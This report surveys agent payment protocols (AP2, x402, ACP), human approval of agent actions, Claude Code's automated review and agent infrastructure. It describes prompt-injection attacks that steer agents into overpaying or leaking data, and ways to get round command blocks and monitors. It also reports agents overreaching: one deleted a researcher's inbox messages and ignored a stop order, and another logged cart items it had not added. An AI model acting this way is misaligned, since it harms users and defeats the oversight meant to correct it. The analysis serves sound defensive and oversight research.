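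One company can play several roles, but the trusted surface must not rely on a language model. The specification assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It also requires all checks to be done by ordinary, predictable code, even when a merchant uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

AP2 separates permission to buy from permission to pay. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers the goods. The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, the processor and, where relevant, the card network, and covers the payment. Each has an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which authorises one exact purchase.

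The two closed mandates contain the same hash of the checkout that the merchant signed, which links them. Changing the price by even a cent would produce a hash that doesn't match, so a thief can't use a Payment Mandate from one order for another.

### Buying the shoes with the user present

Suppose the agent has found a size 9 pair for $95 and the user is holding their phone. The order then goes through these steps:

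1. The agent fills the basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the price. It may also include the returns policy.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and picks a card.
3. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate and sends both to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows the user the order. The user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface creates the signed mandates.
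5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the merchant the token and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant checks that the user approved the order it had signed.
7. The processor checks that the token matches the order and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

This is still close to ordinary online shopping. AP2's specification notes that a traditional checkout can often replace this version, since the user approves the exact order either way.

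### Buying the shoes with the user absent

If the user wants the agent to wait for a lower price, the signatures come in a different order:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and drafts open mandates. They might list three pairs of shoes and two shops, with a maximum payment of $120.
2. The user approves these limits on the trusted surface and leaves. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
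3. When the price drops, the agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the checkout.
4. The agent signs the two closed mandates with its own key. Each includes a hash that ties it to the open mandate behind it.
5. The credential provider checks the payment against the limits on amount and payee, and then issues a token.
6. The merchant checks the shoes and the shop against the open Checkout Mandate. The processor takes the payment, and both sign receipts as before.

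| Party | What it signs | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| User, on the trusted surface | Present: the exact order and payment. Absent: the limits | Present: the shoes, shop and price. Absent: only the limits |
| Shopping agent | Present: no mandate. Absent: the exact order and payment | Whether the order fits the limits |
| Merchant | The checkout and a receipt | Whether the mandate matches its checkout and, if the user is absent, the limits on goods and shops |
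| Credential provider | No mandate, but it releases the token | Whether someone it trusts signed the payment and, if the user is absent, the limits on money and payee |
| Payment processor | A payment receipt | Whether the payment belongs to this checkout |

In one version of AP2, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential for signing the mandates. In the other, the agent's developer signs for the user after getting the user's consent. The second version is simpler, but the shop has to trust the developer's account of what the user approved.

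Splitting the mandates also gives the user some privacy. The shop doesn't need the Payment Mandate, so it doesn't have to learn that the user would have paid $120 for shoes it offered at $95. But a shop that processes its own payments would see the $120 limit.

### What the limits can express

Version 0.2 of AP2 defines two limits for open Checkout Mandates: a list of acceptable products, identified by number, and a list of allowed merchants. A user who wants "comfortable running shoes in size 9" can't express that directly with either limit. The user can approve a list of particular shoes, which leaves the agent little to decide, or omit the product list and rely mainly on the spending limit.

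AP2's own sample purchase is at the strict end, and the agent's only real decision is whether to buy. The user allows one model of gold sneaker, in women's size 9, from one shop, for up to $200. The shoes cost $199, and the permission expires after an hour.

Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a merchant or payment firm must reject a purchase that carries any limit it doesn't recognise. If a merchant can't tell whether an order meets the user's conditions, it can also ask the user to approve the exact purchase. This protects users when a request is vague, but even an agent with broad permission may still have to wait for the user's approval.

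Payment Mandates can also allow repeat purchases. If a mandate permits n payments of up to m dollars each, with a total budget of B, the agent can spend at most:

min(n × m, B)

With a $1,000 budget, twelve monthly purchases of up to $120 could cost at most $1,000 in total, not $1,440. The limit holds only if the firms checking the mandate track earlier payments. AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it has no rules for dividing a budget between them.

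An agent waiting for a sale needs permission that lasts longer than an hour. The specification recommends the shortest duration that lets the agent finish, and advises developers to show users their active mandates. A user who forgets about a three-week mandate may buy shoes elsewhere and then receive a second pair that the agent bought.

### The move to the FIDO Alliance

In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords. Two FIDO working groups are now continuing to standardise it. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related system it developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to define and communicate a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove that consent to banks and card networks.

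Kaushik argues for a common standard mainly because rival payment systems could otherwise represent consent in incompatible ways. A merchant might then need separate software for each company's agents. The transfer should also ease other firms' concerns about one competitor controlling the protocol, but FIDO's involvement doesn't mean merchants have adopted it.

### x402 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

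Coinbase's x402 is for a much simpler kind of purchase, in which a program pays for something as part of a web request. It uses a status code, 402 "Payment Required", that had gone almost unused. Suppose the shoe buyer's agent wants price data from a service that charges one cent:

1. The agent requests the data.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs permission to transfer one cent in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a steady value, usually against the dollar.
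4. The agent repeats the request with the signed permission attached.
5. A firm called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee. The server returns the data.

With x402, an agent can pay without a card or an account with the seller, which suits payments too small for a checkout page. But no card issuer can reverse a completed blockchain transfer, so x402 is a poor replacement for a card's buyer protection on a $95 order.

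Paying by stablecoin also enforces fewer of the user's wishes than paying by card. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an issuer can check a card token's merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves. On a blockchain, the stablecoin's program checks only the fields that the wallet signed. In the usual x402 set-up, these include the recipient, amount and time limit, but not the order. A wallet can include a hash of the order's terms in what it signs, much as AP2 does. A Coinbase system that combines this with further checks accounted for 0.5% of the 26,653 payments the researchers sampled.

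The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, stays closer to card payments. According to *AP2 vs ACP vs x402* (2026), a blog post by the payments company BlindPay, the agent first negotiates a basket with the shop, then uses a payment token, and Stripe settles the payment. You et al. describe the token as a card credential with a limited scope. An agent with a token for one $95 order could do much less damage than one with the card number.

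| | AP2 | x402 | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authorises the payment | Separate signed mandates for the goods and the money | A signed stablecoin transfer | A limited card token |
| Who enforces the limits | The merchant and payment firms | The stablecoin's program, for the signed fields | The token's issuer |
| Best suited to | Purchases that need proof of what the user allowed | Small payments for data and online services | Ordinary checkout through an assistant |

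Agents can combine these systems. For example, an AP2 extension makes the payment through x402, so the mandates can still record what the user approved. However, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that protections such as these operate only where a merchant has adopted them.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid AP2 mandate is good evidence that the user approved certain limits and that the purchase met them. It can't show that the agent chose well, or that nobody influenced the agent before it signed.

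Suppose the user allows three pairs of shoes at up to $120, and the agent pays $119 for a pair that another approved shop sells for $95. The merchant signed the correct price, the payment was below the limit, and every signature is valid, but the user has overpaid by $24. The records would look the same whether the agent searched badly or someone deliberately steered it.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports tests in which agents completed valid AP2 purchases that no longer matched the user's request. The weakness appeared across 17 Google models, three unrelated agent frameworks and Google's own consumer assistant, so it is unlikely to be a fault in one model. The proposed defence enforces the signed request as a limit on what the agent may do, and asks the user to confirm any spending the request doesn't cover.

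Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AP2 version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate*. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol. No complete public AP2 deployment was available, so they built a test system and demonstrated all eight threats on it, along with countermeasures. The demonstrations show that the threats are technically possible, but not how often they would occur in real shops.

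The AP2 specification partly anticipates this. It accepts that a manipulated agent may choose badly and relies on the limits to contain the damage. For example, a $120 mandate prevents a $400 purchase, whatever led the agent to attempt it.

The same mandate could make a smaller mistake harder to undo. If the user disputes the charge for the $119 shoes, the shop can produce signed proof that the order was within the limits. AP2 specifies how to verify this proof but does not cover the dispute process. Unless dispute rules also consider how the agent reached its decision, better records of consent could help shops more than users.

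Having the user approve the final order would catch some of these mistakes. The trusted surface can show that the shoes cost $119, but it doesn't have to show the $95 pair that the agent passed over. People also check requests less reliably when they have to approve many of them.

Blockchain payments also have security problems. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that x402 is "not yet fully secure by construction". Aviv and colleagues cite earlier work by Hu and Rong, who found that no protocol fully ensured both the integrity of an authorisation and accountability for the payment that follows.

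### Pilots and purchases

In September 2026, the Bundesbank reported that agent payments had a small market share. Some products were in use, but many were still in tests or pilots, and there had been no broad launch.

The card networks' announcements fit that description. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), written for a Nordic summit, collects several of them. In July, Visa announced live agent transactions in Europe with more than 30 issuers and merchants. Mastercard reports that all its European issuers can now use Agent Pay, its system for payments by registered agents. It also worked with Danske Bank to complete what it calls Denmark's first payment made entirely by an AI agent. These announcements show that the technology can process real payments, but not how many customers use it or how much they spend.

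Meta's Muse is better evidence of consumer demand. According to Birch, Meta told investors that shopping was Muse's most common use and that purchases averaged more than $200. About 10 million people had downloaded the app within 40 days. The total spent can't be calculated without the number of purchases, but if 1% of those people had each made one $200 purchase, it would be $20 million, and if 10% had, $200 million.

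Muse's popularity is also weak evidence for the new protocols, because Amazon's complaint about stored login details suggests that Muse does at least some of its shopping through accounts made for people. Users may be willing to let agents buy things long before most shops can check a mandate.

x402 has by far the largest published transaction count, because anyone can inspect payments on a public blockchain. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase, over 280 days to June 2026. Together they were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each.

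Most of these payments are poor evidence that agents are buying from independent sellers. Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and where it went:

| Kind of payment | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: the payer paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed group | 21.2% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group of wallets | 63.8% |
| Unattributed: the money left any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% |

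Internal payments can be legitimate. Companies that provide agent wallets, which are accounts agents can spend from, often fund many of them from one central account. A linked group may therefore reflect one company's internal bookkeeping, though it still isn't evidence of outside customers. The 491,587 paying addresses aren't a count of agents either, since one operator can control many wallets.

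Ling and colleagues could rule out fictitious payments for at most $20.3 million, or about $72,000 a day. They could trace only $187,861, or about $671 a day, to a service they could name. Actual independent spending could be anywhere between these figures. The number of payments is especially easy to inflate because facilitators cover the network fees. Reproducing the entire count would cost about $356,000 in fees.

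Other counts differ widely. Using a smaller list of facilitators, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, worth $639,049. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) cites a dashboard count of about 130 million payments across several blockchains by May 2026, and reports that monthly volume had fallen since peaking in late 2025.

Sellers' income indicates demand better than the number of payments does. In June 2026, Coinbase's x402 catalogue listed 25,163 resources that accepted payment on Base, but these shared only 811 distinct recipients. Of those recipients, 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

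## Human approval of agent actions

A payment mandate lets a user set limits once and then leave. Most other agent actions, such as editing files, sending email and running commands, have no equivalent, so the usual safeguard is for the agent to ask the user for approval each time.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

Approval comes before an action. For example, the agent proposes to order a $119 pair of shoes and waits for the user to allow or refuse. Monitoring means watching the agent while it works, and interruption means stopping it partway, for instance if it puts boots in the basket instead of shoes. Review means checking the finished result and undoing whatever is wrong.

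Interrupting an agent works only if the person notices the problem in time and the agent stops. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and ignored an order to stop. Reviewing an action afterward is fine for a purchase that can be returned, such as shoes, but it can't undo the leak of a password.

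People tend to require approval less often as they gain experience with an agent. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt it more often.

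### Where the approval prompt came from

Ordinary software shows a prompt such as "Delete this file?" just after someone has clicked "delete". The person knows what they meant to do, and the prompt gives them a chance to catch a mistake. An agent's approval prompt looks similar, but the person didn't choose the action. They first have to work out what the command does and why the agent proposed it, and they may have to do this hundreds of times in a session.

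Developers probably kept the dialogue box because it was easy to add. The harness already carries out the model's actions, so it only has to pause for approval first. The dialogue box also leaves the decision, and much of the blame, with the user.

The weaknesses of human approval were known before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which few people paid attention to phone apps' permission screens, and people accepted familiar-looking consent boxes out of habit. Many agents' prompts are harder to read than those were. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information to judge by than any other common format.

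### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports the largest test of how well people use these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

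The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a language model to decide whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

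The testers were not risking their own files, and the study covered only one product. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this test, and a stricter check catches more harmful commands partly because it blocks more commands of every kind. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. A gap this wide would probably remain under better test conditions, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how an engineer guarding their own company's database would perform.

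### What users do with real prompts

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since most of those commands are probably harmless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Some may only want a change, but they are evidently reading the plans they reject.

As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules covered all Python or Node commands, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so without automated review, the agent's actions in those sessions would often go unreviewed.

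Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because all of the sessions had been flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which one.

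### How automated review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder go ahead without review.
2. For riskier actions, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If it says to block, the model reviews the same action again and reasons through it before deciding.
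4. If the answer is still no, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether it approves. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent reads, which might contain a hidden prompt injection.

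The original version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

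When dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the check would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones. If it sent every block to the user, five out of six would be false alarms, and the user might soon learn to approve these requests too. Letting the agent try another way first avoids most of these interruptions.

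The August article reports later improvements. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and changes made in response cut its miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of injections succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

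### Deciding in advance

People who get tired of answering the same question could answer it once. Yan tested this in August 2026 in a preregistered trial with 113 US participants who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

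One group of 34 approved or refused each action. A second group of 44 had a model that allowed some actions and asked them about the rest. The remaining 35 set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who decided case by case blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with automated review blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote rules blocked only 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

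The rules failed mostly because they put off the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreaching actions in this trial, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that information.

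People in the group with rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the case-by-case group. Yan's study can't establish why, but part of the reason may be that people who chose "never" no longer saw those prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. Participants in all three groups reported high control over the assistant, including the group that blocked the least.

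The automated group's result reflects its human fallback more than its model. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people then approved 46% of them. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, along with three necessary actions. Claude Code's auto mode blocks first, which may be one reason it looks so much better in Anthropic's test.

The trial lasted about 11 minutes per person and involved no real money or data. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, although the original sample gave a similar result. Approving an action outside the task isn't always a mistake. In the case-by-case group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome.

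Software could try to learn rules from people's past approvals instead. However, *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

### Checking what the agent did

People might do better with a full record of the agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three Microsoft studies of such records, known as traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, a browser agent that shows its plan, steps and screenshots.

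In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could correct it as it went. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, when the cart held only two.

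The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the three types of summary, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

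The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that included the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants who correctly spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 without it. Overall accuracy was 77% with it and 73% without, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6), possibly because a row of green ticks reassured them.

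Programmers who test an agent's work can miss errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly broken in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which the supplied checks did not detect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

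In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required checks, but only 35 produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Five participants produced evidence of this kind but didn't recognise what it meant.

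A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obviously broken result, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect may be weaker than it looks. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, which is a concern for products that let beginners create software they could not have written.

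### Showing what an action adds up to

Sometimes an approval prompt leaves out the information the user needs to judge the request. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that it breaks their rule.

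A study reported in November 2026 compared four approval screens. Each of the 80 unpaid volunteers used one screen to decide on six safe and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
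| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The user's instruction to send only totals appears beside this statement. The person makes the judgement and can follow links to the events behind the statement.

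More information seemed to help, but it is uncertain whether organising it by consequence helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, and the analysis was exploratory. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one dangerous request in a thousand.

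Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that tracks where each file came from as an automatic gate, with no person involved. Two small open-weight agents carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 attacks without the gate and in 13 with it. The agents also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks with the gate, 206 out of 240 instead of 214. The researchers suggest letting the gate handle the cases it can decide and sending people those where evidence is missing.

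### A filesystem that shows effects

The same problem arises when users approve coding agents' commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approvals.) User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision.

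When an agent asks for approval to run `cargo build`, the prompt shows only that command, which normally just builds a program. If the project includes a malicious component, the command can also read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. Even an attentive user would probably approve it, because the prompt looks the same in either case. Blocking particular commands doesn't help much either, because an agent that can't use the usual command to delete a file can delete it through Python.

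Zhong and colleagues propose moving the controls into the filesystem, the part of the computer that stores and retrieves files, because it can observe what a command really does. With their version, YoloFS, the build would go like this:

1. The agent runs the command without asking.
2. When the malicious component tries to read the SSH key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. The user can refuse once or make the refusal a rule.
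3. YoloFS keeps any changes to files in a separate staging area, so the originals stay as they were.
4. After the command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and keeps or discards them. The agent can't make this decision itself.

The user therefore answers questions about sensitive files as they come up and reviews everything else once, at the end. Reading a secret needs approval in advance because nobody can undo it, but the user can review deletions at the end and restore files then.

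Claude Code attempted 11 test tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the original files were still safe. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced average interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, with nearly the same success rate. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4, by running commands in a sandbox first.

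These projects contained at most 41 lines of code, and a program answered the permission requests. Zhong and colleagues therefore didn't test whether people would notice the deleted folder in the final review. The studies of traces and silent defects give some reason to doubt that they would, especially if the list of changes is long. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't take back an email or cancel an order.

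### Which decisions people judge well

People seem to judge best when the question is about what they want and the prompt describes the outcome in plain language. In Yan's case-by-case group, 88% allowed the call to the airport but only 21% allowed a public post saying they were travelling, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two. Most of the testers who saw raw commands could not have been reading them so closely.

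Some choices also depend on things only the user knows. Several people in the aquarium task cared whether the agent had used weekend prices, and two wanted the discount for local residents. A better model could find the prices but would still have to ask about the family. This fits the high rejection rate for plans, which describe an overall approach that users can compare with what they had in mind.

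People do much worse at spotting what an approval prompt leaves out, such as the $95 pair when the prompt is for the $119 shoes, or the SSH key when it is for a build command. They also struggle when a correct decision requires knowledge they don't have, or when the hundredth request looks like the previous 99.

Agents should ask fewer questions and make each one more informative. A developer might require user approval for the plan, spending above a limit and anything irreversible, and leave routine commands to an automated check. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone. It also recommends letting users reject a whole approach, because an agent denied access to a password file might otherwise look for the password elsewhere.

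Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of critical systems. Its data suggest that an approval prompt is not enough for such a review. An engineer would also need time, relevant knowledge and a way to see the action's likely effects, and probably should not be answering dozens of minor requests in the same session.

### Does automated review count as human control?

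Control includes the ability to see, limit, stop and correct what an agent does, and to hold someone accountable for it. Auto mode provides some of this control. Users can add rules about what to block, switch to manual approval, and take over after repeated refusals. They can also forbid some actions outright, and the check will then block those actions even if the user later requests them.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which surveys 21 research papers and systems and five commercial agents, criticises review by language models for low transparency and accountability. Commercial agents tend to offer such review as the only alternative to constant approval requests, and users can't always control it. In Claude Code, one company supplies the agent, the reviewer and the default rules. The agent and the reviewer could miss the same problems, although hiding the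 agent's explanations from the reviewer reduces one source of shared error.

When the check lets a dangerous command through, nobody has approved it. An approval prompt formally closes this gap, since the log records that the user clicked "yes". But Dissanayake and colleagues argue that leaving final approval to users is not enough to make them meaningfully responsible. A user who approves 49 harmless commands and then a dangerous one without reading it is answerable for the result despite having exercised little control over it.

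Automated review can still count as human control, sometimes more so than a stream of approval prompts, if people choose the limits, can inspect what the check allowed as well as what it blocked, and can reverse its mistakes. Someone must also be accountable for commands it should have blocked but didn't. If the vendor can change the rules without users noticing, the vendor's staff control the agent rather than its users.

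On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. Users can still choose manual approval, but those who keep the default will see far fewer prompts.

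## Does infrastructure for agents strengthen or weaken control?

Users who no longer answer dozens of approval prompts need other limits on what their agents do. Credentials, mandates and agent interfaces can provide some, but they also let agents do more while nobody is watching. It is therefore an open question whether this infrastructure gives people more control over agents or less.

### The case that it strengthens control

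*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents, that shape how agents interact with the world. It compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect good and bad drivers alike, and a model's safety training to driver training, which changes the driver.

They describe nine kinds of infrastructure with three functions: attribution, interaction and response. The table applies each kind to the shoe errand.

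| Function | Infrastructure | Possible use in the shoe errand |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | A court can find the customer behind the agent |
| Attribution | Certification | An auditor vouches that the agent deletes card details after use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | The shop blocks one faulty agent without blocking others that run on the same model |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Agents order through a separate entrance, which the shop can close |
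| Interaction | Oversight layers | The user, or an automated check, can refuse the $400 boots |
| Interaction | Communication between agents | The shopping agent arranges a delivery date with the courier's agent |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | An escrow account holds the $95 until the shoes arrive |
| Response | Incident reporting | The agent reports a shop that hides prompt injections in its reviews |
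| Response | Rollbacks | The shop or bank reverses a mistaken order |

The argument that such infrastructure strengthens control has three premises:

1. To control an agent, people must be able to trace its actions to someone answerable, limit what it may do, and withdraw its authority.
2. Systems built for people can't provide this when agents look like people.
3. Systems built for agents can.

Control clearly needs attribution, limits and revocation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out in its summary that even a very well-trained model doesn't assure a shop that a person will answer for an illegal order. But these three tools aren't enough by themselves. Tracing a mistake doesn't settle who should pay for it, so Chan and colleagues call infrastructure "a platform for policies and norms". Revocation also comes too late for irreversible harm. And if orders become easy to reverse, developers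 and users have less reason to prevent bad ones. Chan and colleagues suggest handling this like insurance, so that users who want the right to reverse an agent's actions pay a premium or part of the cost.

Systems built for humans can supply some control over agents. They can't tell an agent from its owner when it uses the owner's password, but they can still limit what it does. A bank can already freeze an account after suspicious payments, whoever made them. Chan and colleagues point out that a site could watch for visitors who act faster than people and restrict their access. This would in effect be a separate channel for agents, without a new interface, though it would work less well as agents learned to imitate human timing.

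Most of the dispute is about whether agent infrastructure can do better. Adoption is voluntary, and much of the infrastructure is useless until others adopt it. For example, an agent ID helps only if shops recognise it, and two agents can talk only if they share a protocol. Chan and colleagues single out oversight layers and rollbacks as exceptions, because they help a user whose agent malfunctions even if few other people have them. A developer with limited resources might sensibly start with these.

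The worst actors have the least reason to take part, and a fraudster can leave an agent unregistered. Chan and colleagues' best answer is that others could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, much as browsers warn people about websites without a secure connection. They also suggest that businesses and other agents file incident reports about agents running on private computers, where no AI company can monitor them. Both measures help, but people can only refuse to deal with an unregistered agent if they recognise that it is an agent.

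Infrastructure can also give a few companies too much power. An agent developer might design a reputation system that ignores rival agents' records, just as a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) presents agents as a way to free users from closed platforms by connecting services that don't cooperate. But it acknowledges that a large enough agent provider would gain bargaining power over those services, so users might become locked in to the agent provider instead. A company that can switch off millions of agents has control over them, but the agents' users and the public may have very little.

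Even widely adopted infrastructure can be flawed. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks without verifying the routes they announce. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. A version that can verify routes has spread slowly, partly because everyone depends on the old one.

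Certificates have a poor record too. TRUSTe, later TrustARC, sold privacy certificates to websites and often didn't perform the checks it advertised. Research cited by Chan and colleagues found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because the owners of untrustworthy sites were more eager to buy one. An "approved agent" badge could have the same problems.

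The evidence for this side is therefore mostly about what infrastructure could do. Zhu and Cai conclude from their review that MCP and A2A help systems work together but don't make delegation trustworthy. They found better evidence for agents' growing ability to act than for anyone's ability to verify the results or recover from failure. Their rule of thumb, "justified delegation", is to expand an agent's powers only as evidence improves that people can do both.

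### The case that it weakens control

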